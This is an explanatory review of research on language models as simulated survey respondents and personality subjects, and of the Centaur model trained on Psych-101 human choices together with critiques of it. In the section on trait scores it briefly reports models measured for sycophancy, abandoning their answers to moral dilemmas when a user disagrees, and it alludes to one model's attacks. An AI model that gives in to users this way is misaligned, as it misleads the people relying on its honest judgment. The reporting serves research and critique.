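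These results look worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%. The newer model may account for some of the difference, but the questions probably matter more. Interviews about a person's life and answers to other survey questions are close in subject to the General Social Survey, while many of Peng's studies were on topics that the twins' data barely covered. Neither team tested this explanation by varying how closely the questions were related to the data the model had about the same people.

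### Simulated polls in 2026

*Science Advances* has since published the twin study, according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September. Later that month, the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, reported its own test. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans, Black adults and some other groups. Smith (2026) explains in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Both errors are to be expected if a model gives most members of a group the answer it predicts is typical of them.

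Models do better on questions that pollsters ask often. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that one simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The model may have learned the usual answers from published polls. The three work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 US Senate races, simulated data had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages.

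A more modest use of a language model is to adjust a conventional estimate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system of this kind that was more accurate than methods without a language model, though those methods achieved most of the same accuracy. The system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model. On questions kept out of its training, 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% for giving every group the national result.

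### When a person would change their mind

In psychology, an opinion is usually a fairly lasting tendency to judge something favourably or unfavourably. The person normally has reasons for it, may revise it on learning something new, and acts on it at least some of the time. A survey answer is evidence of such a tendency, but sometimes poor evidence. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no settled view on the issues pollsters ask about and choose an answer more or less on the spot. So unstable answers alone don't distinguish a model from people, and when a model's answer matches a person's, the person may not have had an opinion on the issue.

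One sign of a real opinion is that it responds to new circumstances in a way that fits the person's reasons. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere built a test called HugAgent to see whether models can predict these responses. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they interviewed 54 people about universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. Models then had to infer each person's current beliefs and predict their answers in new hypothetical situations. The best result was 77.6% for current beliefs and 68.6% for new situations. In the new situations, people repeated their own answers 85.7% of the time after two weeks.

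The models had particular trouble predicting whether a person would change position. On health care, GPT-4o got this right only 49.4% of the time, although when it did predict a change, it was right about the direction in 88.9% of cases. More interview material did not always help, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B in new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the amount grew. An interview may show clearly what someone thinks without showing how much it would take to change their mind. Two people who give the same answer in a poll can differ greatly in this respect, so a twin that reproduces a person's answer may still mispredict when that person would change it.

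### The structure of personality

A personality *trait* is a fairly stable tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way across many situations. The most common system, the *Big Five*, describes people by their openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Psychologists found these dimensions by looking at which descriptions go together. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, so both descriptions count towards extraversion.

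Language models' own scores on these questionnaires tend to be flattering. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04, according to *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports that GPT-4o also scored high on a scale meant to detect people who present themselves as better than they are. But when the model simulated whole populations, it reproduced known differences between men and women and between students of different subjects.

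Models also reproduce some of the relations between traits. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions. In people, self-control tends to go with conscientiousness and low neuroticism. The post-trained models showed this pattern clearly, while the base models showed it weakly or not at all. Post-training therefore made the answers more human-like, although it usually makes models worse at predicting people's choices. But the pattern could arise solely because some runs of a model give more flattering self-descriptions than others, which would raise scores for self-control and conscientiousness and lower scores for neuroticism.

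Recall of published results cannot explain every such match. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a 2026 study by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy. They had GPT-4 write one personality questionnaire based on the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and another based on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 predicted the average score on each question before anyone had answered it, and the researchers then gave both questionnaires to 600 people. The predictions correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. GPT-4 also predicted which answers would tend to go together, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.69 respectively.

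The researchers then gave GPT-4 a Bosch oven manual and a description of a landscape from *The Lord of the Rings*. It still produced questions resembling those in a personality test, although many were vague or narrow. Much of the psychological content must therefore have come from what GPT-4 had learned about how people describe themselves. People's answers to the astrological questions also support this, because they formed broader patterns similar to the established dimensions of personality, rather than the groups that astrology predicts.

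This is good evidence that ordinary language contains the structure of human personality and that a model can learn it, but much weaker evidence that the model has a personality. Someone could predict that most people will agree with "I am loyal to my friends", and that those who enjoy parties will also enjoy meeting strangers, without resembling any of those people. The team warns that predicting average answers does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

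### From trait scores to behaviour

Psychologists value trait scores largely because they help to predict what people do. Walter Mischel pointed out in 1968 that these scores seldom correlate above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation, although they are better at predicting behaviour averaged over many situations. To test whether language models' trait scores predict their behaviour, Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from human experiments. The tasks measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about uncertainty, and sycophancy, meaning how readily a model gave up its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed.

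Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with associations in the human direction in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the last figure was reliably above chance. The study did not include reasoning models.

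These figures are hard to compare with human ones because studies of people compare many individuals with different personalities, whereas Han and colleagues calculated each model's figures from repeated runs of that model with different prompts and settings. The closest human equivalent would be asking whether one person takes more risks on days when their extraversion score is slightly higher, and a weak result would not be surprising there either.

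A second experiment avoids much of this problem because it changed the trait scores considerably. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, which in people is associated with giving in to others, or to have strong self-control, which is associated with taking fewer risks. It was easy to tell from the questionnaire scores which runs had received these instructions, but hard to tell from the models' behaviour. Across three wordings, the agreeableness prompt had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy, and the self-control prompt had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

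The gap resembles the one between Mythos 5's moral judgments and its attacks, but here the researchers used prompts to change how the models described themselves and could see whether their behaviour changed too. In people, a trait is supposed to cause both questionnaire answers and behaviour, so the same agreeable disposition leads someone to tick "I avoid arguments" and to back down when a friend objects. If the models' answers had come from such a disposition, changing it should have affected both, but the prompts mostly changed only the self-description.

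## Centaur: a model trained on ten million human choices

Most of the studies so far used language models that companies had trained for other purposes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained Centaur on people's recorded choices in psychology experiments.

For each kind of task, psychologists usually build a separate *domain-specific cognitive model*, a mathematical theory of how people do that task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn or plan. In 1990 Allen Newell argued that psychology needed unified theories that cover many tasks. As a step towards such a theory, Binz and colleagues set out to build a single model that could predict people's behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

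### Psych-101

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues looked for experiments with public records of every trial, and kept those they could turn into text without losing much information. The tasks include slot machines, gambles, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories. The team wrote the text for each experiment by hand, staying close to the original instructions. Each transcript covers one person's whole session.

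The experiments differ greatly in size. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists 2,611,240 choices, almost a quarter of the dataset, from a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects.

A much smaller experiment, with 73 participants, illustrates the text the model receives. The transcript opens with instructions to repeatedly choose the better of two fictitious products, A and R, by pressing a key. Four experts have rated each product 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). Their ratings are listed in order of reliability, with validities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Each decision then takes up one line of text. The first line gives "Product A ratings: [0 1 1 1]", then [1 0 0 1] for product R, and ends with "You press A", with double angle brackets around the last letter to mark it as the person's response. This person chose the product with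 three positive ratings, although the most reliable expert preferred the other one. The remaining decisions follow in the same format, about 96 per person.

### How Centaur was trained

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept these weights fixed during training and added small sets of new weights called *low-rank adapters*.

A layer in the original model multiplies its input X by a large matrix of weights W. With an adapter, the output Y becomes

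Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices and α controls how much they contribute. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, and L₂ expands those eight numbers to the size of the layer's output. If a layer takes in 8,000 numbers and puts out 8,000, W has 64 million weights, but the adapter has only 2 × 8 × 8,000 = 128,000. Over the whole model, the new weights amount to 0.15% of the original number, or about 100 million.

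The team then ran the model through all the training transcripts once, adjusting the adapters to make people's responses more probable. They counted errors only on the responses inside the angle brackets, so in the product experiment Centaur learned to predict which key the person would press, but not which ratings would come next. The training reduced the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of people's responses, which the researchers later also used as a score. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training made the model fit the training transcripts too closely.

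Centaur is Llama with a small correction, and it keeps everything Llama learned from ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues' results on gambles suggest that the correction may work partly by getting Llama to use information about people that it already contained.

### Predicting new participants

In each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) when predicting the next choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the domain-specific models.

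Raising *e* to minus the NLL converts it back into a probability. Centaur's score is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of e^−0.44, or about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the domain-specific models. The gain on a typical choice is therefore small, at seven or eight percentage points, and Cohen's d is about 0.2 in both comparisons. Over a session of 100 choices, however, a difference of 0.14 per choice makes the person's actual sequence e^14, or about 1.2 million, times more probable under Centaur than under Llama.

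Centaur outperformed the domain-specific models in all but one of the experiments where the team had one. The exception was a task on judging grammar, where the competitor was a table of how often people gave each response on each trial, which is not really a theory. Even without any training on Psych-101, Llama came close to the models that psychologists had designed for these tasks.

Centaur had one advantage in this comparison, which is that it can adapt to each person using the earlier part of the transcript. Each domain-specific model used the same parameter values for everyone, so it could not adjust to, for example, how much weight a particular person gives to losses. A further analysis by Binz and colleagues suggests that this matters. For one experiment on gambles and one on delayed payments, they estimated the best score any model could achieve from the current question alone, given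 that people answer it differently. Centaur beat this limit by also using the rest of the transcript. When it had to predict each response independently, it only matched the domain-specific models.

The team tested three versions of Llama fine-tuned for other purposes, including following instructions and reasoning, and none predicted people's choices better than the base model. Centaur's improvement therefore came from the human choices it was trained on rather than from fine-tuning in general.

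### Predicting new experiments

A model could do well on new participants by learning the usual pattern of responses in each experiment, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments not in Psych-101.

The first test changed the cover story of the *two-step task*. In the Psych-101 version, a participant chooses one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets, and asks an alien there for treasure. Each spaceship usually flies to one planet but sometimes goes to the other. The test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The second test changed the structure of the horizon task by adding a third slot machine to the usual two. Psych-101 has tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The third test used logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Psych-101 has problems on probability and causes, but the team had deliberately left out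 logical reasoning.

The table gives the NLL in each test, with the equivalent probability in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Domain-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic problems | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

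Centaur's lead over Llama was about as large in the first two of these new experiments as in the known ones, so it had learned more than the wording of particular tasks. In the experiment with three slot machines, its lead over the domain-specific model is less impressive than it looks, because that model used parameter values from the two-machine task and did little better than guessing, which would give each choice a probability of 33%. For the logic problems, the team had no domain-specific model that could sensibly carry over from the training data, so the result shows only that fine-tuning helped.

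Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur had a better average score than Llama in all six, although the difference was not statistically significant in one, a long sequence of linked decisions (p = 0.144). A smaller version of Centaur, built on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on new ones. The larger model's broader knowledge may therefore help it predict behavior in new experiments.

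### Letting Centaur do the experiment

Binz and colleagues also ran open-loop simulations of three tasks, in which Centaur had to continue from its own responses.

In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78. Unlike GPT-3, Centaur also used directed exploration about as much as people did.

The two-step task shows whether a model reproduces the differences between people. Suppose a spaceship flies to the planet it visits less often, and the participant finds treasure there. Someone using *model-free* learning repeats rewarded choices, so they take the same spaceship again. Someone using *model-based* learning considers where each spaceship usually goes, so they take the other one to get back to that planet. Some people mostly use one kind of learning, some mostly use the other, and some mix the two. Centaur's runs showed the same variety, whereas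 the digital twins in the survey studies usually varied less than people do.

The third simulation used a game in which participants predict another player's choices. Some of these other players were human, and the rest were artificial agents whose choices had matching overall statistics. Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time. People in the original study also found the artificial players harder to predict. A general-purpose pattern finder might have done equally well on both, so the gap is some evidence that Centaur isn't one. But it doesn't show that Centaur understands other players as people do, because training on human text and choices could be enough to make a model expect human behaviour.

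These simulations covered only three tasks. CogBench is a set of tests that measures ten features of behaviour, such as willingness to take risks. Centaur was closer to people than Llama was on all ten, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

### Response times and brain activity

A choice is only the end of a mental process, so psychologists also measure how long people take to make it. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain between the options. Binz and colleagues measured Centaur's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities across the options, and used this to predict nearly four million response times. The statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's uncertainty and 77% for the domain-specific models'.

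This is evidence that Centaur's predictions are uncertain on the same choices that people find uncertain, but not that the two go through similar steps. People slow down on difficult choices, whereas Centaur does about the same amount of computation for each token, however evenly balanced the options are.

Centaur's internal activity also predicted people's brain activity slightly better than Llama's did. In a test with five people reading sentences, the average correlation was only 0.007 higher.

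### Finding a readable theory of product choice

Centaur's predictions don't explain why people choose as they do, because its knowledge is spread over billions of weights. Binz and colleagues therefore used it to help find a simpler theory that people can read. They returned to the experiment with the two products and four experts.

The original study compared three strategies. Each gives every expert a weight and adds up the weights of the experts who rated a product positively. The product with the higher total is the more likely choice. The table shows each strategy applied to two products, one with ratings [1 0 0 1] and the other with ratings [0 1 1 1].

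| Strategy | Weights of the four experts | Total for [1 0 0 1] | Total for [0 1 1 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Take the best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 |

The take-the-best strategy gives each expert more weight than all the less reliable experts combined, so the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the products always decides the outcome.

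The first new idea came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave it transcripts from the experiment and asked it to explain each person's strategy. One of its explanations was that the person picks the product with more positive ratings and, if the products are tied, follows the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted people's choices better than any of the three original strategies.

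They measured the fit with the *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here L is the probability that a theory gives to all the recorded choices together, and k is the number of parameters fitted to the data. A lower AIC is better. The 2k term penalizes flexibility, because a theory with more adjustable parameters can fit almost any data more closely. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

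The DeepSeek-R1 rule had an AIC of 181.7, while Centaur's was 72.5. This gap showed that the rule was missing something predictable in people's choices. Without Centaur, the researchers could not have told whether the rule's errors came from a flaw in the rule or from people being erratic.

*Scientific regret minimisation*, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced in 2020, is a method for improving a theory by comparing it with a model that predicts well but is hard to interpret. Researchers find responses that the model predicts much better than the theory does, look for a pattern in them, and revise the theory to account for it. Normally, they must first train the model on a large dataset from the same kind of experiment, but Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur makes this step unnecessary.

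They examined the ten choices with the largest gap between Centaur and the rule. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert, such as [1 0 0 1] over [0 1 1 1]. The rule could not explain this, because it considered the experts' reliability only when there was a tie. The team therefore replaced it with a weighted average of two strategies:

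total = σ × (take-the-best total) + (1 − σ) × (equal-weights total)

The parameter σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person. For the two products in the table, the totals are 1.125σ + 2(1 − σ) and 0.875σ + 3(1 − σ). The first is higher when σ is above 0.8, so someone with a σ of 0.9 will tend to follow the most reliable expert. Someone with a σ of 0.5 will tend to follow the majority, as the person in the transcript did with the same pair of ratings.

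The new theory had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and can be written on one line. The new comparison suggests that people combine two strategies simpler than weighted adding, which had seemed the best account among the original three.

The evidence for this theory is limited. The analysis used only participants from the test set, about seven of the experiment's 73. The researchers also found the pattern and measured the improvement in the same people, so the theory still needs a test on new participants. Centaur had already trained on the other participants in this experiment, so the case doesn't show that the method works for an experiment Centaur has never seen.

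The method used Centaur to show which choices were predictable. Any sufficiently accurate model could have done this, so the method does not require Centaur to think like a person. The resulting theory is a claim about people, and Centaur may reach the same predictions in a different way.

### What the researchers claim about a unified theory

Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call a model that predicts behaviour in many domains an important step towards a unified theory of cognition, but do not claim that Centaur is such a theory. They say the next step is to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition".

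The earlier version of the paper also compared Centaur with Newell's twelve criteria for a unified theory. Binz and colleagues judged that it met nine, including using language and learning from its environment. They judged that it failed two, because it makes no claims about how human behaviour arises through childhood development or evolution, and they left self-awareness undecided. One of the nine was that a brain could implement the model. They based this on the finding that Centaur's internal activity helps to predict brain activity, although they acknowledged a clear gap between a transformer and a brain. Such a correlation shows that the two carry some of the same information, but it does not show that a brain could run the same computation.

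The researchers' institute, Helmholtz Munich, announced the model under the title *AI That Thinks Like Us*, which suggests a shared mechanism and goes further than the paper. In the same announcement, Binz more modestly compared Centaur to "a virtual laboratory". Researchers could try different designs of an experiment on Centaur to see which is likely to produce the largest effect, and then run the experiment with people.

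Binz and colleagues left the study of Centaur's mechanism to future work. They proposed breaking its internal activity into simpler features and examining which parts of a transcript it uses for each prediction. This could suggest hypotheses about how people process information, which researchers would then have to test in new experiments on people. They also proposed training networks with other designs from scratch on Psych-101 to see which design best describes human behaviour.

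They also planned to broaden the data. Psych-101 is mostly about learning and decision-making, and most of its participants come from Western, educated and relatively rich populations. It also leaves out information such as participants' age and personality. Its successor, Psych-201, fills some of these gaps. But Da Pelo and colleagues and other critics dispute what Centaur's predictions reveal about the mind, and more data alone would not settle that question.

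## What Centaur's predictions depend on

Centaur might predict people's choices from the information the participants used: the instructions, the options and the results of earlier choices. Or it might rely mainly on patterns in each person's earlier responses. After Binz and colleagues released the model, several groups tried to find out which. They asked Centaur to do things no person could do, removed parts of the text, had Centaur do experiments on its own and compared it with other systems.

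### Digits and milliseconds

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argued that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and therefore behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. O'Grady (2025) described two of their tests in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, written for *Science*. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. In a test of reaction time, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, but people need roughly 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal.

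The memory result follows from how a transformer works. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that people can hold only about three or four items in working memory, and that the items fade unless people actively maintain them. Centaur can look back at any part of a transcript of about 32,000 tokens, and nothing in it fades. The reaction time can only have been a number in the text, because a model of Centaur's size takes longer than a millisecond to produce a token. The result therefore doesn't measure Centaur's speed, but it shows that the right prompt can make Centaur give a time that no person could achieve.

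Centaur can lack a human memory limit and still predict people well on a memory test. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, in which participants repeat lists of digits. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists Centaur's published negative log-likelihood on this experiment as 0.55, compared with 0.94 for the domain-specific model and 2.30 for guessing among ten digits. People recall short lists mostly correctly, so copying the list probably predicts their answers well. A model that has learned to copy could also repeat lists longer than seven digits, which is roughly the human limit.

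Both tests are far from Centaur's training data, which contained no one who recalled 256 digits or reacted in a millisecond. They still fall within the claim by Binz and colleagues that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. People have no experience of 256-digit lists either, yet they fail to recall them because their memory is limited. The digit test is therefore good evidence that Centaur doesn't share the human memory limit, but it doesn't show what Centaur uses to predict choices in ordinary experiments.

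### Taking the task away

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested separately how much Centaur relies on the task and on the person's earlier choices. In some experiments, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the domain-specific models did when the text no longer described a task. In others, it underperformed once they removed the earlier choices. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in the sequence of choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

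A participant's earlier choices can, on their own, help predict the next one. Someone who has picked the left-hand slot machine on most trials will probably pick it again, whether from habit or because it pays better. A model can use this pattern without any information about slot machines. But a model that can predict from the choices alone may still use the rest of the text when it is available.

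A model that sees a person's whole record can also beat the domain-specific models fairly easily, because some of them predicted poorly. In a gardening task with two possible responses, for example, the domain-specific model scored 0.91, worse than the 0.69 for guessing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further by giving Centaur false instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had captured human behaviour best and altered the text in three ways:

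- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the person's responses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time a response was due, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Some press accounts, including one on Neuroscience News, reported the instruction as "Please choose option A", but the paper's instruction was to output J.

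Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the domain-specific models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and better than Llama on two of them. When only the responses were left, it beat the domain-specific models on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate responses.

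Liu and Ding's other results support a more moderate conclusion. Centaur did significantly worse with each kind of altered text than with the original, on every task, so it was using some of what they had removed. They acknowledge that Centaur remains sensitive to context, but suggest that the original text may also have helped because it resembled the training data.

The test with the false instruction has another problem. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a recorded person did, not to follow instructions itself. The altered transcript described someone who was told to always press J but often pressed other keys. A human reader guessing that person's next response would soon stop guessing J every time. Centaur kept predicting the person's real choices, as it had been trained to do.

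The task may also still be fairly clear without the instructions. In one Psych-101 experiment, participants learn to sort shapes into two categories. Each line gives the shape, the key the person pressed and the correct category. A reader could work out the task from a few such lines, and Centaur may be able to too. To find out whether its predictions depend on the task, researchers would have to remove the shapes and the correct categories while keeping the rest of the text as similar as possible.

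### Letting Centaur make its own choices

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur behaves like a person in open-loop simulations, where it continues from its own choices. The title refers to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. The researchers would likewise accept a simulated participant that worked quite differently from a person, as long as it behaved like one.

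One of the three tasks was *reversal learning*, in which people choose between two slot machines for 100 trials. For the first 50 trials, machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%. The probabilities then swap without warning, and people usually change machines several trials later.

Namazova and colleagues used a repetition model, which always predicts that the last choice will be repeated, to show how a model can predict this behaviour well but simulate it badly. Suppose a participant chooses machine 1 on the first 55 trials and machine 2 on the remaining 45. After the first trial, this person repeats the previous choice 98 times and switches once. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 95% would have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.08, far better than the 0.69 for guessing. Its only large error would be on the switch, which is the behaviour the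 experiment is meant to study. In the simulation, the model had no real choices from a person to correct it, so it mostly kept choosing the machine it had started with, regardless of the swap in payoffs.

Centaur had a milder form of the same problem. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it made the choices itself, it switched machines less clearly after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing machine 1 to the end, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama's simulated behaviour was closer to the expected pattern.

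This comparison has two weaknesses. The models had to predict the choices of an artificial learner instead of people, so their prediction scores on this task don't measure how well Centaur predicts humans. The comparison also used a version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, whereas Binz and colleagues built Centaur on the base version. The experiment therefore cannot show that training on human choices made the simulations worse. But neither weakness explains why Centaur sometimes stayed with a machine that had stopped paying.

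A likely reason is that Centaur relies partly on earlier choices. During training, those choices always came from a real person, who would eventually leave a bad machine. In a simulation, Centaur may by chance choose the same machine many times in a row. The transcript then looks like that of someone who strongly prefers that machine, which makes another repeat more likely.

In the second task, the horizon task, participants make either one or six free choices between two machines. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people and used directed exploration to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the machine with the higher average payoff at each stage of the game. People with six choices pick the better machine less often at first, because they are exploring, and more often towards the end. Centaur did not show a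 comparable rise, and the number of choices available did not affect Centaur the way it affects people.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Someone who picks the better machine 70% of the time throughout will earn about as much as someone who improves steadily from 60% to 80%, so total points don't show the change from exploring to using what one has learned. Namazova and colleagues' measure shows this change, but it doesn't distinguish between trying a worse machine to learn about it and choosing it by mistake, so it is a less direct measure of directed exploration than a preference for the less familiar machine.

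The last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number of items, and must work out the current rule from feedback. The rule then changes without warning. People sometimes keep using the old rule or lose track of the right one, but they generally do well. Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people did, and the domain-specific model was better at both predicting and simulating people's choices. Centaur clearly failed on this new task, although it had done well on several others in the original study.

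### Rival systems on the two-step task

Centaur's training on human choices would matter less if ordinary language models could predict people as well as Centaur does. Da Pelo and colleagues tested this with the two-step task, the treasure hunt with spaceships and aliens, using five models that had not been fine-tuned on Psych-101. Each model could look up information about the task in a file, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

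The table compares their results with the published scores for Centaur, Llama 3.1 and a domain-specific model on the magic carpet version of the task.

| System | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the file | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 |
| Domain-specific model | 0.61 |
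| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards removed from the file | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, current rewards removed from the file | 0.69 |
| Guessing | 0.69 |

The file gave the five models information that participants did not have when they made their choices. For each trial, it listed where each spaceship would go and which aliens would give treasure. This probably helped the models predict people's choices, because people learn which aliens tend to give treasure and so choose a rewarding alien more often than chance. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards from the file, the two models they retested did little better than guessing.

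The scores are also not strictly comparable. Binz and colleagues calculated Centaur's score directly from its probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues did not have consistent access to the other models' probabilities, so they asked the models for each choice 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They therefore call the comparison with Centaur descriptive. The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant in their approximate test (p = 0.095), but this does not show that the two were equally good.

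So the experiment supports Da Pelo and colleagues' more general argument that a good score does not require a human-like process, but it does not show that Centaur's training was unnecessary. A system that can look up where the treasure is must be choosing differently from a participant who has to learn it, yet such systems came close to Centaur's score.

Da Pelo and colleagues made a similar point about brain activity. They asked the models to produce activity values for 14 brain regions at each decision, then compared the values with scans of people doing the task. The average correlation was between 0.86 and 0.93. But the instructions included an example of a typical activity pattern, and the models could have achieved high correlations by repeating something close to it every time. Centaur's lower correlations came from a different method, which predicted brain activity from the model's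 internal representations, so the two sets of figures are weak evidence of which system is more like a brain.

### Masking what participants saw

Oh and Gobet provide the strongest evidence against the idea that models like Centaur mainly use a shortcut. They fine-tuned 14 small models on Psych-101, using nearly the same procedure as Binz and colleagues. They then used eight of them to test which parts of a transcript matter, across 27 experiments. The earlier studies by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding covered four experiments each.

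Oh and Gobet divided each transcript into the instructions, the *stimuli* (what the person saw on each trial), the feedback and the person's choices. They then made three versions, each with less information than the last. In the first, they deleted the instructions. In the second, they also masked the stimuli and feedback, replacing specific details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", which kept the layout of each trial but removed its content. In the third, they left only the choices. The last two versions also included a minimal statement of which responses were possible.

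They measured the effect with *information retention*, R:

R = (ln k − NLL of the altered text) / (ln k − NLL of the original text)

k is the number of possible responses, so ln k is the score for guessing. The denominator is how much better than guessing the model does with the full text, and the numerator is how much better it does with the altered text. R is 1 if the change makes no difference, 0 if the model does only as well as guessing with the altered text, and negative if it does worse than guessing.

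The table shows the average results. To make them easier to interpret, the last column converts them to scores in an imaginary two-option task, where guessing scores 0.69 and the full text gives 0.44.

| Text given to the model | R | Score in the imaginary task |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Choices only | −0.26 | 0.76 |

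Making the stimuli and feedback vague accounted for 75.7% of the total loss, compared with 12.5% for removing the instructions and 11.7% for removing the layout. The models therefore needed more than the earlier choices, which would have kept R close to 1 throughout if they had been enough, and more than the choices and usual layout together, since R did not stay high when the stimuli and feedback were vague.

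Like Liu and Ding, Oh and Gobet found that removing the instructions does little damage to Centaur's predictions. They also confirmed that choices alone are enough for good predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined. But choices alone were not enough on average across the 27 experiments, so the shortcut Xie and Zhu found is real but works only in some tasks.

A model that had merely lost information could still give every option the same probability, which would make R equal to 0. These models had negative values because they often gave high probabilities to options that participants didn't choose. The altered transcripts were unlike anything in their training, which may have made their predictions worse than the missing information alone would have. The experiment therefore shows that the models normally depend on the stimuli and feedback, but the 75.7% doesn't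 precisely measure how much information those parts contain. A model trained from the start on masked transcripts might predict choices better from what remains.

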